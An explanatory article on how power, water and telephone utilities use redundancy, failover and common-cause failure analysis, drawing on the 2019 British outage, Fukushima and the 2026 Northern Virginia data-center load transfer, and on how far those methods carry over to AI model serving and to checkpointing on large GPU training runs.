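# Utility-style redundancy and failover as a model for resilient AI compute and serving, and where the comparison fails

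## How do utilities keep serving when parts fail?

Power, water and telephone utilities expect their equipment to break. They keep service running mainly through redundancy, which means owning more equipment than they need, and failover, which means moving work from a failed component or site to a working one, automatically or by hand. Companies that train and run large AI models face similar failures in their chips, networks and power supplies, and they have borrowed much of the utilities' vocabulary. An AI service differs from a power line because its operator can copy the model exactly or change it without a visible outage, a thief can steal it, and another model that behaves differently can replace it. The electric grid is the clearest example of the utility methods because engineers have written down its rules in unusual detail.

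### One lightning strike

At 16:52 on Friday 9 August 2019, lightning hit a 400-kilovolt transmission line north of London. National Grid ESO, the company that then balanced Britain's electricity supply and demand, reconstructed the next 45 minutes, in places to the millisecond, in its *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019).

Protective relays, which open a line's circuit breakers when they detect a fault, disconnected the line at both ends within 74 milliseconds, and it reconnected automatically about twenty seconds later. Usually nothing more happens after a line reconnects. Less than two minutes earlier, lightning had tripped another 400-kilovolt line, in Northumberland, without any generator dropping out. The company handles over 1,000 strikes a year without cutting off any customers, according to National Grid ESO's *The sequence of events of Friday 9th August 2019*.

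This time generators dropped out as well. Small plants on local networks, totaling about 150 megawatts (MW), disconnected themselves, as engineers expect after a lightning strike. The Hornsea offshore wind farm then cut its output from 799 MW to 62 MW because its turbine controllers reacted wrongly to the disturbance. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant shut down when three speed signals did not match, which removed another 244 MW. A grid has to generate as much power as its customers use at all times. When generation falls short, the spinning machines slow down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz. Here it dropped fast enough to trip roughly 350 MW more of small generators, so the grid had lost 1,481 MW within a second or two.

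National Grid ESO was holding about 1,000 MW of fast reserves, the size of the largest single loss it faced that afternoon. Batteries, generators and other contracted sources delivered at least 650 MW within ten seconds and 900 MW within thirty, and the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz. It had begun to climb when a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing another 210 MW. With no reserve left, the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays on the local networks automatically disconnected 931 MW of demand, about 3% of the national total. About 1.1 million customers lost power. Deliberately cutting off some demand to keep serving the rest is called load shedding. Nine seconds later, staff at Little Barford shut down a second gas turbine, bringing the total loss to 1,878 MW, and the load shedding was enough to cover that as well.

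People handled the slower work. Control room staff ordered 1,240 MW more, and the frequency was back at 50 hertz by 16:57. Local networks must wait for instructions before they reconnect anyone, because demand that returns too early can lower the frequency again. The instructions went out in steps from 16:58 to 17:16, and the last customers had power at 17:37. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, found in *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut* that one local network had started reconnecting customers without instructions, which did no harm on the day but could have jeopardised the recovery. Rail passengers waited much longer than 45 minutes. About 60 trains had shut down when the frequency fell below 49 hertz, and half of them needed a technician to come and restart them.

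### The vocabulary, with small numbers

Availability is the share of time a service works. *Resilience of data centre power system* (Müller and Strunz, 2019) gives a standard formula, which divides the mean time between failures by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. A pump that runs 999 hours between failures and takes one hour to fix has an availability of 99.9%, or about 8.8 hours of outage a year. Failover time also reduces availability. A service that takes thirty seconds to fail over and does so once a month loses six minutes a year.

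If a pumping station needs three pumps to meet demand, three pumps are called N, four are N+1, which adds one spare, and six are 2N, which duplicates everything. If each pump works 99% of the time and the pumps fail independently, the station falls short for about 260 hours a year with three pumps and about five hours with four. With six, the shortfall is a few seconds a year if any three pumps can meet demand. If the six are split into two sealed sets of three and the station needs one complete set, the shortfall is nearly eight hours, more than with a single spare. People build separate sets anyway, because the second set can keep running after a burst pipe or burnt-out switchboard that would stop all four pumps of an N+1 station. All these figures assume independent failures, so they don't account for common-cause failures, in which one event or defect disables several supposedly independent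 backups.

The N-1 criterion is a planning rule that requires the system to keep serving after it loses any single major component. Two lines that can each carry 100 MW to a town have a combined capacity of 200 MW, but under N-1 they can support only 100 MW of demand, so half of the capacity sits idle on a normal day. Reserve margin is capacity held above expected peak demand. A region that expects a peak of 100 GW and has 115 GW of generating capacity has a margin of 15%.

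### What grid planners have to show

The N-1 rule has legal force in North America, where the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1) requires planners to run computer models every year of how their part of the grid will perform in the years ahead. For the near term, the models must cover peak demand in year one or two and in year five, and off-peak demand in one of the five years. Planners also vary the assumptions, such as the demand forecast or the date a new line enters service. If a major item like a transformer would take a year or more to replace and the owner's spares might not cover it, planners must study the grid without it.

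Planners then remove components from the model and test the result. In every case the grid must stay stable, with no cascading failure, and no line may carry more than its rating. If the model fails the test, the planners must write a corrective plan, which could include a new line, a change to the relays or a new operating procedure.

If a failed line was the only feed to a village, NERC accepts that the village loses power, whatever the event. Whether a utility may cut off other customers to protect the rest of the system depends on the category of event.

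| Category | What the planner removes from the model | May the planner cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, circuit, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a direct-current line | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | Whatever goes out when a line opens at one end, or when a substation busbar or a circuit breaker faults | Mostly no above 300 kilovolts, mostly yes at or below |
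| P3 | A generator and then, after operators have readjusted the grid, a second component | No, with the same exception |
| P4 | A faulted component, plus what else goes out because a breaker sticks | Mostly no above 300 kilovolts, yes at or below |
| P5 | The same, where a relay or other protective part without a backup fails to work | No above 300 kilovolts, yes at or below |
| P6 | A circuit, transformer or similar component and then, after readjustment, another | Yes |
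| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

In the United States the exception covers planned power cuts of up to 75 MW. To use it in the near term, a planner must first take the proposal through an open process, with an estimate of how many customers would lose power and how that would affect health and safety. For cuts of 25 MW or more planned in the first year studied, the local regulators must also have no objection.

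Beyond P7, NERC lists extreme events, including the loss of a whole substation or of every line along one route, a gas pipeline failure that cuts off fuel to several power stations, a hurricane, and a successful cyberattack. Planners have to study the worse ones. If they find a cascade in simulation, they must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to build a grid that survives it. Britain has its own standard, but NERC's would class the events of August 2019 as extreme, because several generators disconnected in quick succession and operators had no time to readjust in between.

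McCalley and Goossen (2025), in *Data Development and Composite Probabilistic Adequacy Evaluation*, describe the standard as risk-based in spirit, since it generally demands better performance for more likely events, but pass-or-fail in practice. They criticize the pass-or-fail test because it ignores how probable each failure is and how severe its effects on the grid would be, so some operating conditions that pass carry more risk than others that fail. They also note that operators apply the essence of the rule in real time, so N-1 applies to grid operation as well as ten-year planning.

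The rules are still changing. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) lists a successor, TPL-001-6, for ballot in spring 2026. It is part of a programme on plants that feed the grid through power electronics, as modern wind farms like Hornsea do.

### Reserves, adequacy and restarting a dead grid

The planning standard covers wires and transformers, but operators also need spare generation that can respond within minutes. Under BAL-002-3, NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, each operator works out its most severe single contingency, the largest amount of power that one failure could remove, and prepares to have at least that much reserve available. After a large loss, the operator has fifteen minutes to bring supply and demand back into balance, and must then rebuild the reserve for the next failure. NERC excuses an operator from the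 fifteen-minute requirement when several losses together exceed its most severe single contingency. The requirement therefore wouldn't cover an event like Britain's, where 1,878 MW was lost against 1,000 MW of reserve. When the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the previous version of the standard, it ordered a study of the risks from losses larger than the most severe single contingency.

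Fast reserve does little to help if a region has too few power stations to meet demand on a cold January evening. To judge whether a region has enough, planners usually calculate the loss of load expectation, which is the sum, over every day of the year, of the probability that available generation falls short of demand. McCalley and Goossen give the general guideline as less than 0.1 day a year, which people in the industry call "one day in ten years".

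A toy grid shows how the target translates into a reserve margin. Its generators produce 100 MW each and break down at random 5% of the time. Demand reaches 800 MW on twenty days a year and is far lower otherwise. With ten generators, the grid falls short when three or more are out, which has a probability of about 1.15% on a peak day. Over twenty peak days, that comes to 0.23 days a year, more than double the target. An eleventh generator cuts this to 0.03, so the grid needs a margin of 37.5%. Large real grids need a much smaller margin because each generator is a small part of total capacity. The measure counts only the number of days with a shortfall, so a ten-minute shortage in one town weighs as much as an evening without power for a whole state.

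The people and computers that direct generators and lines can fail too. EOP-008-2, NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, requires grid operators to have a backup for their main control center and to complete the move within two hours of losing it. Neither site may depend on the other for the functions the standards require. Once a year the operator has to rehearse the switch, time it, and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. NERC does not require a third site to cover the period when one of the two is out, so here too the design allows for one failure.

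When everything else has failed, operators use black-start units to restore the grid. Most large power stations need electricity from the grid to start, but a black-start unit can start alone. Operators use it to energise a path to the next power station, then connect a little demand to steady the system. They repeat this until the separate islands are big enough to join. EOP-005-3, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires each unit to be tested at least once every three years. Operators must also verify the whole restoration plan by analysis, simulation or testing at least every five years, and train for it annually.

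Spain and Portugal needed their black-start plans on 28 April 2025. Both mainland systems went down completely at 12:33, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. An expert panel blamed an interaction of many factors, including oscillations and poor voltage control, which made the voltage rise quickly and caused generators in Spain to disconnect one after another. A reserve sized to the largest single loss offers little protection against that sort of cascade. Power Peak Digest reports that some first attempts at black start failed, but eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30. The transmission system was fully restored in Portugal at 00:22 and in Spain at 04:00. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also reports that some black-start units failed. The two countries have nearly 60 million people, and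 the last of them waited around 17 hours for power, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

### Water, emergency calls and hospitals

Other utilities use the same ideas in different proportions, mainly because they differ in how much they can store. A power grid can store only a small part of what its customers use, so its backups have to act in seconds. A water utility can fill a tank on a hill overnight. If a town uses 10,000 cubic metres a day and its tank holds 5,000, the pumps can stop for half a day without interrupting supply, because gravity keeps up the pressure. The stored water does have to stay safe to drink. Water utilities also lay many mains in loops, so that water can reach each street from two directions. When a pipe bursts, a crew closes the valves on either side of the break, and only a short stretch loses water.

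Emergency calls can't be stored for later, so the service fails whenever a caller can't get through immediately. Telephone companies therefore rely on diverse circuits, which are two or more routes to the call center that run through different ducts and preferably different exchanges. The routes must be physically separate, because an excavator can cut lines leased from two different companies if both run in the same trench. Many call centers also arrange for a neighboring center to answer when they cannot.

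A hospital needs more reliable power than the grid provides, so it has generators on site. A transfer switch typically moves the critical circuits to them within about ten seconds of an outage, and batteries inside some equipment cover the gap. The generators often feed only part of the building, so the hospital decides in advance which loads to shed. This backup depends on the switching equipment. In August 2019, Ipswich hospital lost power because its own protection systems operated, as National Grid ESO found, whereas Newcastle airport lost power because it was on the list for the grid's automatic load-shedding scheme.

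### What an AI service consists of

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, which anyone with the weights and enough chips can do. Each running copy of the model is called a replica, and it may use a single chip or a group of chips that act as one. If ten replicas can handle the busiest hour, an eleventh makes the service N+1. When a machine fails, the requests on it are lost, but the other copies of the model remain.

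The data centers that house AI chips have backup power, as hospitals do. When the grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply take over at once and carry the load for the minutes that diesel or gas generators need to start. Cooling needs backups too, since chips overheat quickly without it. Müller and Strunz compared two designs for such a system, a larger one with 56 subsystems and a smaller one with 32. Neither has a single point of failure, a part whose loss alone stops the whole system. Both reach the 99.99% availability required for the strictest industry class, which allows less than an hour of outage a year. Fewer pairs of breakdowns would stop the larger design, 23 against 31. But it also has more parts that would push availability below the target while out for repair, 18 against 14.

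When a data center switches to its batteries, the grid suddenly loses a very large customer. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 gigawatts of demand this way (Howland 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region. The drop was about twice the generation that Britain lost in 2019, but it had the opposite effect, because a sudden surplus of power pushes the frequency up. PJM responded by considering standards for ride-through, the ability to stay connected through a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. In November, PJM and NERC each sent proposals on such loads to the federal regulator (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

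## When do backups fail together?

A spare unit helps only if it still works when the first one fails. The pumping-station figures are based on the assumption that pumps break down independently, and a small departure from that assumption changes the results enormously.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

If a building has two power supplies that are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, the chance that both are down at any given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is about 32 seconds a year. But if 5% of each supply's downtime comes from something that stops both, such as a fire in the room they share, the building is without power for about 27 minutes a year. That is roughly fifty times as long, even though each supply is down no more often than before.

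Engineers calculate this with the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic proposed in 1975 for backup safety systems in nuclear plants. It needs one extra number, β (beta), the fraction of a unit's failures that stop all the units at once. If one supply is down for a share Q of the time, both are down for a share of about

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The term βQ covers shared failures, and the squared term covers independent failures that happen to overlap. In the example, shared failures account for more than 26 minutes a year and chance overlaps for 28 seconds. These figures apply only if a shared failure takes as long to repair as an ordinary one. Rausand explains in *Common Cause Failures* that β is also the probability that a unit's failure is a shared one. A technician who finds one supply dead therefore has about a one-in-twenty chance of finding the other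 dead too, compared with one in a thousand if the two were independent.

With a third identical supply the square becomes a cube, but βQ stays exactly as it was.

| Identical supplies | Yearly downtime if no failures are shared | If 1% are shared | If 5% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Two | 32 seconds | 5.8 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Three | 0.03 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 26.3 minutes |

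With a shared fraction of 5%, the third supply saves 28 seconds a year. Cutting the shared fraction to 1% saves 21 minutes a year without a third supply. Zio (2025) gives an extreme example. If fifteen parallel units each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, all of them should fail together less than once in ten billion tries. If they share one power supply that fails once in 100,000 tries, the system fails about 300,000 times more often, and every unit after about the eighth adds almost no reliability.

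The model is crude. It allows a shared cause to stop either one unit or all of them, so it undervalues a third unit wherever a shared cause would stop only two. In Rausand's example, humidity raises the failure rate of every gas detector in a room, but the detectors may fail weeks apart, and good inspection can catch the first failure before the last occurs. Rausand also notes that because the model holds the total failure rate fixed, lowering β turns shared failures into independent ones, whereas removing a shared cause in reality eliminates those failures.

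No one knows β precisely either, because shared failures are rare and the data are thin. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers answer about forty yes-or-no questions and convert the score into a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic units, or 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainty over which components to group together can lead analysts to overestimate shared failure.

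The forty questions mostly measure similarity. A shared failure has a root cause, which explains why one unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed with it. Rausand's list of typical coupling factors includes the same design, hardware, software, location, maintenance staff and procedures. Separation (putting units in different places) protects against fires and floods, while diversity (using different technology or people) protects against design faults and repeated mistakes. Neither replaces the other, since two diesel generators in separate buildings can still run the same faulty controller, and a diesel generator and a gas turbine in one basement can still flood together. Replicas of an AI model are about as similar as backups can get, because any defect in the weights is in every copy.

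### Thirteen generators and a flood

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen emergency diesel generators for its six reactors, two at each of units 1 to 5 and three at unit 6. Ten were in basements and needed seawater for cooling. The other three, at units 2, 4 and 6, were cooled by air.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake brought down a transmission tower and badly damaged a substation, cutting off all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within about a minute the emergency generators started and connected automatically, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). The designers had planned for this failure, and cooling was running normally when the tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake. Units 1 to 5 lost all AC power within the next five minutes.

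Only one of the thirteen generators kept running, unit 6's air-cooled machine, which stood above the flood level. Workers finished a cross-link from it to unit 5 at 05:00 the next morning, so it then supplied two reactors. The air-cooled generators at units 2 and 4 also stood at ground level, but water reached their switching equipment in a basement. Air cooling helped only where everything else the generator depended on stayed dry.

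Assuming independent failures would have produced a useless estimate here. If each generator failed one time in fifty, all ten at units 1 to 5 would fail together about once in a hundred quadrillion emergencies. The beta-factor model does better because its estimate of that probability doesn't shrink as the number of generators grows. But β is an average over many ordinary failures, and it would not have shown how high the water could come.

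Fukushima Daini, the sister plant further south, lost nine of its twelve emergency diesel generators, mostly indirectly. TEPCO, which ran both plants, accounts for each generator in *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)*. All twelve were in second basements, but the water flooded only three. Six others became unusable because the water had flooded equipment they relied on, such as a power panel and an auxiliary pump. Checking only whether the generators themselves could flood would have missed these six.

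The flood at Daiichi disabled Unit 1's backup cooling and the control room instruments along with the backup generators. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power, and the control rooms lost lighting, instruments and controls. Unit 1's isolation condenser, a backup cooling system, had shut down when the power failed, but without instruments the operators at first assumed it was working. The emergency manuals were no help because they were written for operators who could still read the control panels. Staff eventually wired together scavenged car batteries to get readings.

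### Two waves in Northern Virginia

On 22 July 2026, backups worked at so many Northern Virginia data centers at once that they caused trouble for the grid. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) contains PJM's account and a second-by-second timeline from Dominion Energy, the local utility.

It began with one 230-kilovolt line in Ashburn. Each phase had two conductors side by side, and one of them pulled out of the metal sleeve that anchored it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The line short-circuited at 07:56:09, and its protection system disconnected it within two or three cycles of the alternating current (33 to 50 milliseconds).

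Automatic equipment then reclosed the line, as it did after the British lightning strike, because most faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent. The first attempt came immediately, and two more followed from each end of the line, at 07:56:25, 07:56:30, 07:57:25 and 07:57:30. Each time, current flowed into the same short circuit, the voltage in the area dipped again, and the breakers reopened. The voltage dipped six times in 81 seconds, including the original fault, before the breakers locked out. Dominion found that all its protection had worked correctly, and that one data center had been feeding current back into the fault.

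At 07:56:33 data centers moved 2,970 megawatts (MW) of demand to their backup supplies. The lost demand raised the grid's voltage, since lightly loaded lines run at higher voltage. The high voltage then caused a second group of data centers to leave the grid, removing another 1,099 MW at 07:57:40 by Dominion's timing. Demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW across PJM, and from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW in Dominion's own area, a loss of more than a fifth of its load. The records don't fully agree, because PJM's shows demand already at 96,205 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. The findings were still preliminary when the companies presented them in August.

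After losing nearly 4% of its demand, PJM was generating far more power than its customers were using. Much of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids, with exports rising from about 2,100 MW to 5,300 MW within half a minute. The frequency rose only from 60 hertz to 60.092 because PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronized grid many times larger than Britain's. Britain's frequency fell by 1.2 hertz in 2019 after a power loss half the size. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that a private sensor network had detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, adds that the frequency spike was visible across the whole interconnection and took longer than usual to settle.

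PJM ordered generators to cut their output, and the imbalance was back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, while NERC allows thirty. To bring the voltage down, operators and automatic relays switched off capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and connected reactors, which lower it. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

### Why the buildings moved together

By August, PJM had said only that the transfer was likely due to the data centers' "voltage ride-through performance", without listing which settings had triggered it in which buildings. The best evidence on the mechanism comes from an almost identical event two years earlier, which NERC investigated by talking to the data centers' owners.

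On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on another 230-kilovolt line. The fault was again permanent, and reclosing produced six voltage dips, this time in 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centers that the utility had not disconnected.

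Three sorts of backup equipment produced the drop. Battery systems took over the load during each dip and normally returned it to the grid once the voltage recovered. Diesel rotary systems, which use a spinning flywheel to start an engine, also took over at the first dip, but someone typically has to switch them back by hand. The largest effect came from a control scheme that counts dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, it moves the building to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it. NERC's slides call this "3 strikes you're out" (Bauer, 2025, *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*). In the 2024 event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off the grid for hours.

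This kind of counting rule is sensible for one building, because repeated dips may well mean the grid is about to fail and switching to backup early has little downside. But the standard reclosing sequence on a permanently damaged line produces three dips well within a minute, so the rule treats a routine utility procedure as a grid collapse. The timing in 2026 fits the same explanation, since Dominion recorded the first wave eight seconds after the third dip, but that is only an inference.

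Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Engineers chose cautious thresholds because data centers were then too small to affect the grid, and because moving to batteries costs almost nothing while a rack of servers losing power costs a great deal. The industry then grew by copying reference designs across campuses, and the copies tripped together. Protection engineers normally stagger their devices so the one nearest a fault acts first and the rest wait. Nobody had staggered them across buildings with different owners, or coordinated the buildings with the utility's reclosing sequence.

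This event had nearly all of Rausand's coupling factors. The buildings were close enough to experience the same voltage dips, and many used similar equipment, vendor software and settings. Dominion puts the maximum demand of its two Northern Virginia data center clusters at about 6,400 MW, and its area lost the equivalent of 60% of that. No industrial checklist produces a β nearly that high, although β here would measure equipment that operated correctly. Only the first wave fits the usual definition of a common-cause event, because those data centers all responded to the same dips. The second wave was a cascade, in which some buildings left the grid and the resulting high voltage caused others to leave. Britain's small generators had behaved similarly in 2019.

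### How serious was it?

PJM found that the event had no significant reliability impacts despite large swings in voltage and frequency, according to *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* on the grid operator's news site, PJM Inside Lines. The record supports that finding, since no customer is reported to have lost power because of the transfer, and PJM recovered in less than a third of the permitted time. NERC had reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 event, when frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and voltage at 107% of normal, neither high enough to threaten the grid.

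PJM's managers were nevertheless alarmed. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said of the data centers that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". In September David Souder, who runs system operations, called this type of operation "unsustainable" and counted three such events in two years, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026). The third was two and a half times as large as the events of July 2024 and February 2025, which each removed about 1,500 MW of load.

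The two judgments are compatible, because the finding is about one July morning and the warnings are about the trend. NERC points out that planners have historically prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not for the simultaneous loss of this much demand. A surplus of the same size would also be harder to absorb on a night of low demand, when many generators already run near their minimum output. The load's return is another hazard, because several thousand megawatts coming back at once would cause a sudden shortage. The return caused no trouble in 2024 or 2026, but nobody had coordinated it in advance.

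### What riding through would change

Engineers define ride-through with an envelope, a table of how far the voltage may stray and for how long before a customer may disconnect. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) proposes this one for large data centers:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | How long the site must stay connected | What it may do meanwhile |
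|---|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum | Disconnect |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second | Draw its usual power |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely | Draw its usual power |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds | Cut its power in proportion to the voltage |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds | Cut its power in proportion to the voltage |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds | Cut its power as far as it needs to |

A site must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds after the voltage recovers from a dip. Its batteries can still protect the computers during the dip, but the building must then return to grid power instead of starting its generators. Every dip in 2024 lasted less than a tenth of a second, so a site that met this standard would have stayed connected throughout. The voltage peaked at 107% that year, which is within the range where a site must always stay connected.

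The draft also bars a site that is required to ride through from transferring to backup simply because it has counted a certain number of dips. If the site's equipment can't work without such a rule, it must survive at least six dips in ninety seconds, which is just enough to cover the 2024 and 2026 sequences. Dominion already asks large customers to survive six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's area, asks them to survive only two consecutive disturbances, so a site could meet that minimum and still transfer to backup during a sequence like those in 2024 and 2026.

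Even with ride-through, if every owner sets the equipment to disconnect exactly at the minimum, a fault that lasts slightly too long will send all the buildings to backup at once. This should be rare, because the envelope puts the minimum well beyond routine faults. Owners could also choose different thresholds and delays beyond the minimum, so that the buildings disconnect in small groups. NERC advises grid operators to consider the possible loss of data center demand when they set up automatic reclosing, and Savalia, in Power Magazine, asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that customers can set their equipment to match.

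Savalia accepts that riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into a building than current designs permit. Owners would also have to share their settings, install fault recorders, and run tests that raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are working. Some of the changes are software adjustments, and others are redesigns that take years. Savalia concedes that some existing equipment cannot ride through disturbances. An owner who disconnects early also pays almost nothing for the resulting disturbance on the grid, so owners had little reason to spend money on these changes before regulators began to require them.

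## How do AI training clusters cope with failing hardware and power?

A utility adds spare units so that one failure doesn't interrupt service, but each machine added to a large training run makes an interruption more likely, because the run needs all of its machines at once.

### Why one failed machine stops the job

Most training runs on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, and a typical server holds eight of them. The GPUs work in lockstep through a long series of steps. In each step, every group of GPUs processes its own batch of data and calculates gradients, the proposed changes to the model's weights. The groups then add up their gradients and apply the same total, so they all begin the next step with identical weights. If one server fails, part of the calculation is missing and all the others have to wait. The usual response, described in *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman,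 Patel and Lin, 2026), is to swap in another server and restart the whole job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

If machines fail independently, the average time between interruptions is one machine's average time between failures divided by the number of machines. A machine that fails once in five years runs for about 43,800 hours between failures. A job that needs 10,000 of them at once runs for an average of about 4.4 hours between interruptions, and has about a 0.4% chance of running for a day without one. With 100,000 machines, the average falls to 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone, in which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first job failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average.

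### What happened on large runs

Meta's Llama 3 training run, which the company described in 2024, used up to 16,384 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is about once every three hours. Pattabiraman and colleagues give a total of 466 interruptions, which appears to include planned stops. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), hardware caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

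Meta's servers have since become more reliable. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the Llama 3 rate at around four interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.3 for a more recent Meta job, which used about 32,000 GPUs and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Faulty GPU processors used to be the main cause of interruptions but now account for only 7%, while GPU memory accounts for 23%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 97% useful time for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. That run had 175 interruptions, or about one every 12 hours, including 20 deliberate restarts to change code or data.

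Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller run that lost much more time. Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 6,144 GPUs for about three weeks. The job recovered from failures 103 times and spent only 77% of the time on steps that counted toward the final model. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but the GPUs then took another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed, so each restart disrupted training for about an hour. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it was back up to speed, which is roughly what chance would produce with a failure every 4.7 hours. For the last fifth of the run, engineers relaunched the job with better hardware checks, retuned alarms and a different checkpoint frequency. The useful share of time rose from 73% to 92%, although that last stretch lasted only 3.4 days.

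Losses grow quickly beyond this size. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. At the per-server failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, there would be one every 50 minutes, so each server in the bigger cluster seems to fail more often. Lee and colleagues extrapolate from Llama 3 and get a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs and every five minutes at 600,000. Restarts also take longer, partly because all the GPUs have to reconnect to each other. At Meta this took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, and a full restart took up to ten minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, a failure every 18 minutes would leave 44% of the time for training. The true figure would be lower, because the job also has to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint.

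### How often should a run save its state?

Saving a checkpoint takes time, but without frequent checkpoints a failure destroys more work. Suppose a save takes S, the run saves once every T, and failures come once every M on average. Saving then uses a share S/T of the time. A failure strikes halfway between two saves on average, so it destroys T/2 of work once every M. The total loss is

S/T + T/(2M)

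A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −S/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

T = √(2SM)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula, after papers by Young in 1974 and Daly in 2006. At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2S/M).

With a 60-second save and a failure every three hours, as on Llama 3, the formula gives √(2 × 60 × 10,800) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

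| Time between saves | Time spent saving | Time spent repeating lost work | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20.0% | 1.4% | 21.4% |
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 2.8% | 12.8% |
| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 40 minutes | 2.5% | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

Doubling or halving the best interval adds only two or three percentage points to the loss. A ten-minute restart every three hours adds another 5.6 points, but restart time hardly affects how often to save. A version of the formula that Lee and colleagues use includes restart time and gives 20.5 minutes instead of 19. Both versions assume that failures arrive at a steady average rate. Real failures tend to bunch together, so an operator should treat the answer as a starting point.

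The same arithmetic shows why large clusters can't rely on slow saves. With a failure every 18 minutes, a run with 60-second saves should save every six minutes, but would still lose a third of its time, not counting restarts. With one-second saves, made more often, the loss would be about 4%.

### Making saves and restarts cheaper

Large runs have usually sent checkpoints, often terabytes of data, to remote storage every half hour or every hundred steps. ByteDance's system instead saves after every step. It copies each GPU's state into the server's ordinary memory and sends a second copy to another server when the network between the GPUs is idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this slowed training by less than 0.9%, whereas a standard method that pauses training to save every step cut the speed by more than half. The second copy goes to a server outside any group of servers that the system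 might remove together, so one fault is unlikely to destroy both copies. A power cut across the whole site would still erase everything in memory, so a run also needs copies on disk.

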